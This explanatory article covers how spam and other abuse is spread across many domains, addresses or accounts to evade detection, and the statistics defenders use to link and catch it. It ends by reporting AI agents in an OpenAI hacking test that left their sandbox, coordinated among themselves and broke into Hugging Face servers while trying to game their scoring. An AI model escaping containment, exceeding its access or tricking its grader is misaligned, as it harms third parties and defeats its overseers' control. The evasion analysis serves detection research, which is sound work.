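According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the 5,000-message threshold for bulk senders covers everything that one primary domain and its subdomains send to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A company that sends 2,500 messages from solarmora.com and 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com is therefore a bulk sender. Reaching the threshold once makes that status permanent.

Yahoo's rules also date from February 2024, but its *FAQs* define a bulk sender only as one with "a significant volume of mail", and Yahoo says it will not specify a numerical threshold. Yahoo identifies a sender by the authenticated domain or the domain in the From line, and also uses content, IP addresses and other information to check compliance. It now sends complaint reports only for DKIM domains and no longer for IP addresses. According to Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a vendor's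 summary, Yahoo still had not published a threshold in July 2026.

Microsoft announced its version on 2 April 2025 in a blog post, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). The version took effect on 5 May and applies to domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Microsoft's consumer addresses.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
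| Daily volume that makes a domain a bulk sender | About 5,000 | Not published | More than 5,000 |
| Authentication for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Limit on spam rate | 0.3%, with a target below 0.1% | 0.3% | No figure |
| One-click unsubscribe for marketing mail | Yes | Yes | Not in the 2025 requirements |
| Recipients covered | Personal Gmail accounts | Yahoo's consumer mail, including AOL | outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com |

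When a provider publishes its threshold, honest senders learn when the stricter rules apply to them, but everyone else learns how much they can send from one domain without meeting those rules. Yahoo doesn't publish a number, which avoids this problem but leaves senders to guess the threshold.

### Enforcement so far

Google introduced penalties gradually, starting with error codes that identified the sender's problem. In November 2025 it began "ramping up" enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections. The timetable is faster for new domains that cross the 5,000 line than for established ones.

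Google's penalties differ by requirement. If mail lacks authentication, reverse DNS or encryption, Google may slow it, reject it or put it in the spam folder. A bulk sender without one-click unsubscribe, or with a spam rate above 0.3 percent, officially loses only the right to ask Google for help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below 0.3 percent for seven consecutive days. But Google also says that a spam rate above 0.1 percent already hurts a bulk sender's delivery to the inbox. Google's FAQ is inconsistent about the penalty for a missing DMARC record. Its table of penalties lists only the loss of support, but its list of error codes includes one for slowing down bulk mail from domains without a record.

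Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about what happens to mail that fails. dmarcian's *Microsoft Enforces SPF, DKIM, DMARC for High-Volume Senders* (2025) reports that Microsoft changed its plan days before the start and would reject such mail instead of moving it to the junk folder. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* says that Microsoft has rejected the message when a sender receives that error. But Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says that the mail goes to junk first and that rejection may follow, and in August 2026 Microsoft's *Postmaster* page still said that rejections would begin "shortly". Microsoft evidently rejects some mail under the rule, but it is unclear whether it rejects all mail that fails.

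### One domain and 200 domains

Suppose two senders each email 100,000 personal Gmail accounts a day. The first uses one domain and 2,000 IP addresses, so each address sends 50 messages, a tenth of the example limit of 500 used earlier. The second splits the mail equally among 200 domains.

| | One domain | 200 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day from each domain | 100,000 | 500 |
| Bulk sender under Google's count | Yes, permanently | No |
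| SPF and DKIM | Both | Either |
| DMARC record and matching From line | Required | Not required |
| One-click unsubscribe for marketing mail | Required | Not required |
| Reverse DNS and encryption | Required | Required |
| Spam rate below 0.3% | Required | Required |

By Google's count, the first sender is at 20 times the threshold, however many addresses he uses. Using 200 subdomains wouldn't help him either, because they all belong to one primary domain. The second sender is far below the threshold, and by the formula N > V / T, he needs only 21 domains to stay under it.

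The threshold of 5,000 messages a day therefore hardly affects snowshoe spammers like those Spamhaus described in 2009, who typically used hundreds of domains. Each provider also counts separately, so a domain that sends 4,000 messages a day to Gmail and 4,000 to Outlook.com is below both thresholds.

But staying below the threshold doesn't gain a spammer much. The requirements he avoids are mostly easy to meet, and the pharmacy spammer of December 2018 was already authenticating his mail in the way the rules would require years later. The minimum requirements for small senders may matter more, because they push even a domain that sends 500 messages a day to authenticate its mail, which lets receivers track its reputation.

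Gmail also limits how much mail it accepts within a given time from each domain and each IP address. Domains that share an address share its quota, and once they use it up, none of them can send from that address. A spammer with 200 domains on two or three rented addresses would soon reach the limit, so they need either many addresses as well as many domains, or the addresses of someone with a much larger quota.

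### Complaints at 500 messages a day

Spreading mail over many domains reduces the number of complaints against each domain but not the complaint rate. Spam Resource (2025), a site about e-mail delivery, argues that the usual tricks of keeping volume low and using multiple domains backfire, because even a few complaints produce a high complaint rate when a domain sends few messages.

If recipients report 0.2 percent of the messages in the example, the sender with one domain gets about 200 complaints a day, and his daily rate stays close to 0.2 percent. With 200 domains, each gets an average of one complaint a day. If complaints are independent, about 53 of the domains get two or more on a given day. Two complaints in 500 messages are 0.4 percent, so those domains exceed Google's limit even though the operation as a whole does not. Over a week, 88 percent of the domains would exceed it at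 least once.

Spam Resource is therefore right that a small domain can easily have a high complaint rate on some days, though it will have a rate of zero on others. How much this hurts a spammer depends on how a provider treats domains that send little mail. Google says it calculates the rate daily, but does not say whether it adjusts for such domains. If it does not, honest small senders would suffer too. A club newsletter with 500 messages a day and a true complaint rate of 0.05 percent would still get two or more complaints on about ten days a year.

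Spam Resource's other evidence is that its author regularly gets requests for help from cold emailers whose messages go to spam. This shows that spreading often fails, but it doesn't establish the failure rate, because senders who reach the inbox have no reason to ask.

### Cold email

Marketers took the term "cold email" from the cold call, a sales call to a stranger. M3AAWG defines cold email as unsolicited mail from an otherwise legitimate and identifiable sender who wants a sale or other professional benefit from a recipient they have no connection with.

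Spamhaus reports a rise in businesses that do this on a large scale, though it gives no figures. These businesses buy addresses, or collect names from LinkedIn and fill in missing e-mail addresses from other data. They register large sets of throwaway domains that closely resemble their main one. They use a language model to rewrite the same message many times, and send the versions through legitimate services, including Microsoft Outlook and Google's business mail. Some senders also use tools that generate fake interactions with their messages, so that providers believe recipients want them.

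This is recognisably snowshoe spamming, but the mail no longer comes from an address that the spammer rents. A receiver that blocked one of Google's mail servers would lose messages from many innocent senders. Spamhaus (2022) used the phrase "too big to block" for well-known domains that criminals use to redirect victims to their own sites, and the phrase applies at least as well to these servers.

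The servers also hide a bad sender among good ones. According to M3AAWG's *Sender Best Common Practices* (2026), one advantage of shared addresses is that many customers dilute the damage from one customer's mistakes. Suppose a server sends a million messages a day, 500 of them cold emails, and 2 percent of the recipients of those 500 complain. Those ten complaints would give a dedicated address a complaint rate of 2 percent, nearly seven times Google's limit, but they add only 0.001 percentage points to the shared server's rate. Because other customers' mail dilutes the sender's, he doesn't need many addresses of his own.

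M3AAWG advises mail services to sign each customer's messages with that customer's own domain or subdomain, which lets receivers tell the customers apart. The domain then has to do the work that the IP address once did, and throwaway domains are meant to defeat exactly that. Each part of the method weakens one kind of check but leaves other evidence:

| What the sender does | Check that it weakens | Evidence that remains |
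|---|---|---|
| Sends through Google or Microsoft | IP blocklists | The sending domain, and the provider's own account records |
| Uses many throwaway domains | Domain reputation, the 5,000 line | Similar names, registration in batches |
| Varies the wording | Searches for identical text | The same company and the same offer |
| Fakes interest in the messages | Measures of what recipients want | Complaints and spamtrap hits |

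The snowshoe spammers of 2009 used random words and shell companies to avoid being recognised. A business selling under its own name needs recipients to recognise it, so its throwaway domains resemble its main one. This resemblance is a weakness because an observer who collects enough of the domains can link them by name alone, although an impostor might have registered some.

Google and Microsoft could probably link the accounts more reliably than any recipient, for example by payment details or by the addresses customers log in from. A hosting company was in a similar position in 2009, because it could see where a spammer's tunnelled mail came from. Google tells other mail services that they are responsible for their clients' sending practices and should immediately remove any client who sends spam. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft are responsible for the cold email sent from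 their own servers.

The bulk-sender rules don't apply to most of this mail, because cold email goes mainly to people at work. Google's rules cover only mail to personal accounts, not to the Workspace accounts that businesses use, and Microsoft's and Yahoo's cover only their consumer services. Ordinary spam filters still examine cold email, but a company that wrote to 100,000 business addresses a day from a single domain would not count as a bulk sender under any of the three providers' rules.

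### The marketers' defence

Companies that sell cold email campaigns distinguish them from spam. Martal's *Cold Email vs Spam in 2026*, for example, separates "compliant cold outreach" from mass unsolicited messages and claims that sales teams rate cold email 40 percent more effective than social media for finding customers. Martal sells such campaigns, and even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure whether recipients agreed to be emailed.

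The senders' better arguments are that the law permits their mail and that it isn't bulk mail. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act lets businesses email strangers if they follow its rules. In Europe, senders claim a "legitimate interest", one of the grounds on which the GDPR lets companies use personal data without consent. Senders also say their mail isn't bulk because the messages are personal and go to one recipient at a time.

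Spamhaus agrees that a message to a stranger can be legitimate, that businesses sometimes have reason to approach a prospective customer, and that some of the practices it condemns may comply with current guidelines. But it says that automation and scale turn cold email into spam. In its view, 10,000 copies sent one at a time are still bulk mail, and adding a first name doesn't create a relationship with the recipient. Spamhaus treats both the senders and the platforms that help them as spammers, and considers cold email for its blocklists if it is sent in bulk and hits its spamtraps.

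Language models make the word "bulk" harder to apply. Spamhaus defines bulk mail as a batch of messages with "substantively identical content". Ten thousand rewordings of one sales pitch still meet that definition. But if a model studied each recipient's business and wrote each one a different proposal, the messages might have little in common except their sender. The recipients would not have consented to those either, but it would be harder for a filter to identify them as one mailing.

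M3AAWG, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, took a narrower position in November 2025. Spam Resource reports that it condemned "deceptive" cold email, meaning unsolicited messages that imitate one-to-one correspondence. Spam Resource's author dislikes cold email but concedes that any correspondence between strangers has to begin with an unrequested message.

In August 2026, M3AAWG advised companies whose main domain has a bad reputation not to switch to a lookalike domain to get their mail delivered, because "this is what spammers do" and mailbox providers view it negatively. The group recommends subdomains instead, which Google would count together with the main domain. It also warns that customers who learn to trust example-promo.com may then trust a criminal's example-promotions.com.

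Starting afresh with a new domain is not easy either. M3AAWG describes an unknown reputation as similar to a bad one, and suggests raising the volume over about six weeks. It warns that artificial warming, which uses fake traffic to shorten this period, "may be illegal". A spammer who discards domains after a few days must either skip the slow start and face more suspicion, or prepare replacements weeks in advance.

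### Spamhaus's automated list today

Some spammers have not moved to Google or Microsoft, and snowshoe operations are still among the main targets of CSS. Spamhaus says the list normally holds 2 to 4 million entries and gains 300,000 to 400,000 a day. The list also covers hacked machines and senders with badly kept mailing lists, so these figures are not a count of snowshoe addresses.

A CSS entry generally expires three days after the last detection, though chronic offenders stay longer. The totals imply that the average entry lasts between 5 days (2 million / 400,000) and 13 days (4 million / 300,000). Many addresses must therefore keep sending spam after CSS lists them, or count as chronic offenders. Spammers apparently don't always abandon an address once it is listed, perhaps because it still works with receivers that don't use Spamhaus.

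According to Spamhaus, a single spamtrap hit is not enough for a listing, which always results from several events and several rules. This helps operations that spread their mail thinly. An address that hits a trap once in 64 days, as in the earlier example of 2,304 scattered addresses, may never produce enough evidence by itself.

Receivers can also use CSS on mail that reaches them through a large mail service. Spamhaus recommends that they do a second check after accepting a message, looking up the earlier servers named in its header and the addresses that host its links. If a cold emailer's website is hosted on a listed address, this check can catch the message even though it came from Google.

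### Counting in IPv6

The /64 that CSS uses as its smallest IPv6 unit is too small if a customer has more than one. Registry guidelines that Spamhaus quotes suggest a /48 for an ordinary site, which contains 65,536 separate /64 blocks. A spammer with one /48 could send ten messages from each block, or 655,360 in total, and a list that counted every /64 separately would record 65,536 small senders.

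CSS can therefore extend a listing to a larger block when a very large number of addresses in different /64s of the same network send spam. Spamhaus says this keeps the list from growing too large to use and makes it much harder for spammers to exploit the size of IPv6. Spamhaus does not say how many /64s trigger the larger listing.

The right size for a block depends on how the provider has divided its network. If it gives each business a /48, listing that /48 affects one customer. If it gives each customer a /64, the same listing could affect 65,536 of them. Some providers put several customers in one /64, so an innocent customer can share a listing with a spammer even at the smallest size CSS uses. Spamhaus advises such customers to ask their provider for their own /64 and move their mail there. That solves the problem for customers who know about it, but they have to do the work of escaping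 a listing someone else caused.

### The rollout that Spamhaus stopped

On 9 November 2022 Spamhaus began adding a new kind of entry to CSS, based on what it called long-term behaviour rules. It kept the details secret so spammers could not adapt. Judging by the name, the rules seem to have combined evidence about an address over a longer period, which would help against addresses that send too little to attract attention in a few days.

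Spamhaus expected the rules to add 1.5 million listings over four to six months, roughly doubling the list. It planned to add only about 50,000 a day, because some mistakes might appear only when receivers used the data on real mail. It said almost all the new entries concerned people who abused the internet deliberately, not the owners of hacked machines.

When the number of listings reached about 1.4 million, users reported false positives, and in early February Spamhaus stopped adding entries. It spent about a month revising the rules. When it switched them back on, more than 900,000 addresses were listed and the number was rising. Spamhaus never said how many of the 1.4 million listings were wrong, and the drop of about 500,000 doesn't show this, because entries may also have expired during the pause.

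The gradual start limited the damage, but nearly three months passed before the complaints led Spamhaus to stop. This may be partly because a wrongly blocked sender often doesn't know which list caused the problem, and the receiver doesn't see the mail it refused.

### The network operators' own mailing list

In August 2025, subscribers to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) noticed that Spamhaus had listed the mail servers that NANOG's list used. One subscriber found the entry in CSS and thought it mattered little which Spamhaus list it was on. Levine (2025), who had described in 2010 how blocklists work, replied that it did matter, because CSS is automatic and relies on a variety of clues, some of them obscure.

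As an example, he mentioned links to domains that use the same name servers as phishing sites. He did not claim to know that this had caused the NANOG listing, but a mailing list can easily trigger such a rule because its servers pass on whatever links its subscribers write. Shared name servers can connect a criminal's domains to one another, but also to innocent ones, because some providers run the same name servers for millions of customers. Levine said that Spamhaus knew this and presumably allowed for it.

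He was surprised by the listing because he considered the error rate quite low and had not seen a similar false positive for some time. Spamhaus also describes its false positives as extremely low, but doesn't give a rate. CSS adds so many entries that if even one in 10,000 were wrong, it would list 30 to 40 innocent senders every day. Few of them would have network engineers on a mailing list to notice the mistake.

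## How much spreading can hide: the statistics

The 2,304 addresses in the earlier spamtrap example were almost invisible one at a time but easy to notice as a group. Basic statistics shows how general this pattern is and how much an operation gains by adding sources.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a receiver gets mail from M = 1,000,000 sources, and the daily count from each typically differs from its average by about 50 messages (standard deviation s = 50). One operation controls N = 2,304 of the sources and makes each send m = 5 extra messages a day, a tenth of s. The receiver could not notice five extra messages from a single source whose count often varies by 50.

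Together, the operation's sources send Nm = 11,520 extra messages. The more the total normally varies, the harder these are for the receiver to detect. If the sources vary independently, their highs and lows partly cancel, so the variation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of sources. For example, four sources that each vary by 50 vary by 100 together, rather than 200.

| | All sources added up | Only the operation's sources |
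|---|---|---|
| Normal variation of the total | s√M = 50,000 | s√N = 2,400 |
| Extra messages | 11,520 | 11,520 |
| Signal in standard deviations | Nm / (s√M) = 0.23 | m√N / s = 4.8 |
| How often chance produces as much | 41% of days | Once in 1.3 million days |

The extra mail is the same in both columns, but a receiver that has linked the sources no longer has to find it among the ups and downs of 997,696 others. (The last row assumes that the totals follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.)

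Adding up several days helps in the same way. The signal grows with the square root of the number of days, so a second day raises the linked signal from 4.8 to 6.8. In principle, a year would raise the unlinked signal to 4.4, but only if the receiver knew what a normal year's mail looked like to within a tiny fraction of a percent.

### Four times the sources for twice the mail

Suppose the receiver acts when a linked group reaches 3 standard deviations. To stay below that, the operation must keep m√N/s under 3, so its hidden total Nm must be less than 3s√N.

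| Sources | Most extra messages a day | Per source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 7,200 | 3.1 |
| 9,216 | 14,400 | 1.6 |
| 230,400 | 72,000 | 0.3 |

Doubling the hidden total takes four times as many sources. If every source rents for the same amount, the rent per hidden message doubles. Spreading is much more effective against a receiver that judges each source separately, because the hidden total grows in proportion to the number of sources. Against a receiver that checks only the combined total, the operation can hide at most 3s√M, or 150,000 messages, however many sources it uses.

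The formal precedent comes from steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagined a criminal who divides secret data among many pictures on his computer. The police have software that estimates how much of each picture's capacity holds hidden data, but it is too inaccurate to tell whether any one picture contains some. The police found all the pictures on one disk, so they don't need to work out which ones belong together.

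Ker analysed three ways to combine the estimates: counting how many are above zero, averaging them, and a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the whole set fits two hypotheses, that some pictures hold data and that none do. With all three, the amount the criminal can hide at a given risk grows with the square root of the number of pictures. Averaging does worse if the software sometimes makes extremely large errors, because one such error can outweigh the other estimates.

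In Ker's experiments on 14,000 photographs, detection was just beginning to work, though poorly, in three cases:

| Pictures | Share of capacity used | Hidden data, in full pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

In Ker's tests, a hundred times as many pictures could hide about ten times as much data. This fits the square-root relation, though Ker tried too few combinations to check it precisely. In his dissertation, Filler proved a similar law for single files, under which the amount of data a file can safely hide grows with the square root of its size.

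Ker also found that the criminal is often better off filling a few pictures completely than hiding a little in each. A full picture adds the same amount to a count of positive estimates as a nearly empty one, and an average depends only on the total amount hidden. Spreading the data thinly therefore protects mainly against people who examine the pictures one by one.

### The cost of testing many groups

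A signal of 4.8 is convincing if the receiver tested only one group. But it might test every registrant, name server and batch of registrations, and some innocent groups will score high by chance. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) uses a standard approximation for the highest of n chance results, √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million groups, it gives 5.3. With that many groups, the receiver should expect an average of 0.8 innocent ones to match or exceed the guilty group's 4.8, so it could not act on the score alone.

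The operation in the example would reach 5.3 if it had about 2,800 sources instead of 2,304, or if the receiver watched it for a second day. The threshold rises slowly with the number of groups tested, reaching only 6.4 for a billion. The receiver can therefore test many groups with little loss of sensitivity, provided that it chooses them without looking at the counts it is about to test. If it picked the 2,304 sources with the highest counts from a million innocent ones, they would average 3.1 standard deviations above normal and score 150 as a group.

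The link has to come from something else, such as registration times or shared name servers. For password guessing, Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr propose shared software as another clue in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*. Attackers who spread their guesses over many machines probably run the same software on all of them, because that is simpler and cheaper.

### Wrong links and shared variation

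Linking is rarely perfect. Let c be the share of the operation's sources that the receiver finds, and q the share of the linked group that really belongs to the operation. The signal becomes

(m√N / s) × √(cq).

If the receiver finds half the guilty sources and half of its group is innocent, √(cq) is one half and the signal falls from 4.8 to 2.4. Adding up all million sources is the extreme case. It includes every guilty source, but q is only 0.0023, and the formula gives 0.23 again. Pooling can therefore still work when a fair number of the links are wrong, but if the receiver blocks the whole group, it also blocks the innocent senders in it.

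The assumption that sources vary independently matters more. If any two sources have a correlation of ρ, the linked signal is

m√N / (s√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two sources, but it cuts the signal from 4.8 to 0.98. Adding more sources with the same m could never raise the signal above 1, so the square-root limit no longer constrains the operation. Mail volumes do rise and fall together, for example at Christmas. A receiver can remove some of this shared variation by comparing the group with similar senders on the same day. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), describes work by Hall and Jin in which correlations, once known, can even make detection easier.

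Pooling also magnifies small mistakes about what is normal. Ker's software was almost unbiased on his 14,000 photographs, but on some other kinds of picture it estimated hidden data at 0.5 percent of capacity or more when there was none. That error hardly matters for one picture, but over a large collection it looks exactly like a little hidden data in every picture, and it caused many false alarms in the pooled tests. In the mail example, if a receiver's estimate of normal volume is five messages too low for each of 2,304 honest customers of one host, their combined score would be 4.8.

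### Detecting sources that nobody has linked

When there are no links, another option besides adding everything up is to test the number of unusual results. Donoho and Jin developed a method for this, which the statistician John Tukey had called "higher criticism". Tukey illustrated the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5.

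Higher criticism does this at many cut-offs. At each one, it counts the sources above the cut-off, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the difference by the normal variation of that number. It then takes the highest result. The table shows the method applied to a million sources, 1,000 of which stand out by 2 standard deviations each.

| Cut-off | Sources expected above it by chance | Extra sources above it | Signal in standard deviations |
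|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 477 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 67 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Adding up all the sources would give a signal of only 2.0. The best cut-off is well above the level of the guilty sources, because innocent ones become scarce faster than guilty ones as the cut-off rises. Since the method tries many cut-offs, it needs a higher threshold for raising an alarm than a single test does. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, that threshold was about 3.3 for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and it hardly changes with the number of sources. In 100 simulated repetitions of this example, the scores with and without the guilty sources were well separated.

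If only 100 sources in a million belong to the operation, Donoho and Jin's theory gives two limits:

- Each source must stand out by about 2.1 standard deviations before any method can detect that the operation exists.
- Each must stand out by about 4.3 before a receiver can pick out the sources themselves.

Between these limits, a receiver could tell that someone was running a scattered operation without knowing which sources to block. At 4.3, a cut-off at the same level would catch about half of the 100 guilty sources and nine innocent ones.

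The limits describe what happens as the number of sources grows indefinitely, and a million sources is too few to reach the first limit. If 100 sources stood out by 2.1, a cut-off of 4.3 would find fewer than two of them, on top of the nine sources expected by chance. If they stood out by 3, a cut-off of 4.5 would find about ten sources where chance predicts three or four, which would be noticeable. Donoho and Jin acknowledge that the samples needed close to the boundary can be enormous. In one case that is detectable in theory, they calculated that the expected signal would still be too weak with ten billion sources.

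Higher criticism would not detect the operation with 2,304 sources, each unusual by only 0.1 standard deviations. The operation would add about one source to the 1,350 expected by chance above a cut-off of 3 standard deviations. The method can find rare, moderately unusual sources, but detecting sources this close to normal requires linking them to one another.

Detection also requires a measure of how unusual each source is. Donoho and Jin's review describes a system for detecting disease outbreaks that ranks a district's latest case count against its past counts. With 99 days of history, the most extreme result possible is 1 in 100. A deviation of 4.3 standard deviations corresponds to about 1 in 117,000, and a ranking that fine would need about 320 years of daily counts. Snowshoe addresses often have only a few days of history, so a receiver would have to compare them with other new senders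 instead.

### Password guessing from many machines

The best test of these ideas outside mail comes from attacks on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Attackers guess usernames and passwords, and common defences block any machine that fails too often. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from different addresses. The usernames started at "aaa" and went up in sequence across the machines, which revealed the coordination. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) follows a similar botnet that kept breaking into Linux machines for several years.

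In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), Javed and Paxson looked for such attacks in records from 2005 to 2012 at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users. They first removed 7,476 machines that were easy to catch individually, because each had failed to log in to one server at least 20 times within an hour and had never succeeded. That left about 500 password logins a day.

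Their method first detects an attack and only then looks for the machines behind it. For the first step, they counted failures in each batch of 100 logins across the whole site. Legitimate users failed about 7 times per batch, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If logins failed independently, the standard deviation would be 2.55. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.018 between any two logins in a batch, presumably because someone who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. The researchers therefore used a model that allowed for the extra variation.

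The detector keeps a running total, so it can catch an attack even when no single batch looks extreme. For each batch, it adds the number of failures minus 12, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20. A normal batch with 7 failures lowers the total by 5. An attack that adds 10 failures per batch brings the count to 17 and raises the total by 5, so the alarm comes after five batches, or about a day.

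The researchers' model predicts one false alarm in 3,720 batches. They reported this as two a year, but at five batches a day it works out to one every two years, or about four over the whole period. When they ran the detector on data from which they had tried to remove all attacks, it raised 12 alarms. Real failures seem to cluster even more than the model predicts.

For the second step, the researchers discarded alarms that a single machine could explain, about three quarters of the total. They then excluded anyone who had logged in successfully before with the same username, or one that differed by a single character. Finally, they looked for machines that attacked the same servers or tried the same usernames, an overlap they called "coordination glue". They did much of this by hand.

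| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Periods of suspected attack | 99 |
| False alarms among them | 9 |
| Attacks linked by shared target servers | 62 |
| Attacks linked by the username "root" | 25 |
| Attacks with no link the researchers could identify | 3 |
| Attacking machines | 9,306 |
| Innocent machines wrongly linked | 37 |

The 90 real attacks formed 35 campaigns, some lasting weeks. Two broke in, one apparently without the laboratory noticing.

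A server that counted only each machine's failed attempts on that server would have missed all 35 campaigns, because the attackers averaged about two attempts per server per hour. But many of the machines tried dozens of servers, so the laboratory could have caught a large share of the campaigns by adding up each machine's failures across the site. At least three campaigns could be caught only with the full method. In one of these, 1,734 machines attacked five servers, and each machine made fewer than six attempts an hour.

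The low number of wrong links is encouraging but not conclusive. No independent record showed which machines were attackers, so the researchers mostly relied on whether a machine ever logged in successfully. They also could not count the attacks that the first step missed.

The researchers calculated that an attacker who added nine failures per batch could make 45 guesses a day unnoticed. That estimate seems too high, because nine extra failures would raise the running total by 4 per batch and set off the alarm after about six batches. The limit an attacker could sustain is probably closer to five per batch, or 25 guesses a day. Either limit applies to the whole site, so an attacker cannot raise it by using more machines.

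The site-wide count worked at the laboratory because there were few legitimate logins to hide among. If the batches varied independently, a site with 100 times as many logins would have about ten times as much normal variation, and an attacker could hide about ten times as many guesses. Larger sites would have to rely more on linking, or on help from other sites. Javed and Paxson found that 16 of the 35 campaigns also appeared in at least one of four data sets from elsewhere, with an average of about 70 percent of the attacking machines in common.

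## 2025 and 2026: AI activity spread over many accounts and agents, and how it was noticed

Companies that sell access to AI models, like people who run mail servers, have to decide what unit to count activity by. The obvious unit is the account, but one customer can open many. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

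### The 24,000 accounts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China. People ran the accounts, so this is a case of dilution against an AI provider, not by an AI acting alone.

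The three companies reportedly used proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts. Some traffic went directly to Anthropic and some went through cloud companies that also offer Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, much as a shared mail server mixes cold email with everyone else's mail.

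The totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over two months that would be 11 a day, which is hardly suspicious. Moonshot's average was much higher, at least 3,400 per account, because it used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Its accounts were of several types, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

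| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and signs of common infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

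A shared payment method links accounts to one another but may lead only to the proxy service. Request metadata, the information that accompanies a request besides its text, apparently identified who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek's coordinated timing, which helped expose its accounts, may have served a purpose besides disguise. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was balancing the load among the accounts, which also makes a large job faster and more reliable.

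The requests were another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Linking accounts by repeated wording alone would be risky, because honest customers of one app may all send the prompt its developer wrote. Anthropic has not said how many innocent accounts its detection tools flag.

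Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. Without a starting date for any of the three campaigns, there is no way to tell how long spreading the activity over many accounts delayed detection.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have verified the figures. Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly at the time of publication. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but its post describes the kinds of evidence without including records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also had a political interest in the result, because it supports American export controls on advanced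 chips and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. The shared payments and timing are plausible signs that the accounts were linked, and mail investigators have used similar signs for years. The attribution to particular laboratories is harder to assess, because it rests mainly on metadata that only Anthropic has seen.

### The 1,200 agents

The second case involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a prepared program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some of them left their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

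METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

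Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. He works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was one of METR's three investigators.

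No one had told the agents to form a group. Many had received tasks that an error had made impossible, and they looked for a way to trick the scoring program. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Even before the agents found one another, they had behaved alike because they had the same problem.

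METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, but they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The message count is probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which required interpretation.

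### How Hugging Face noticed

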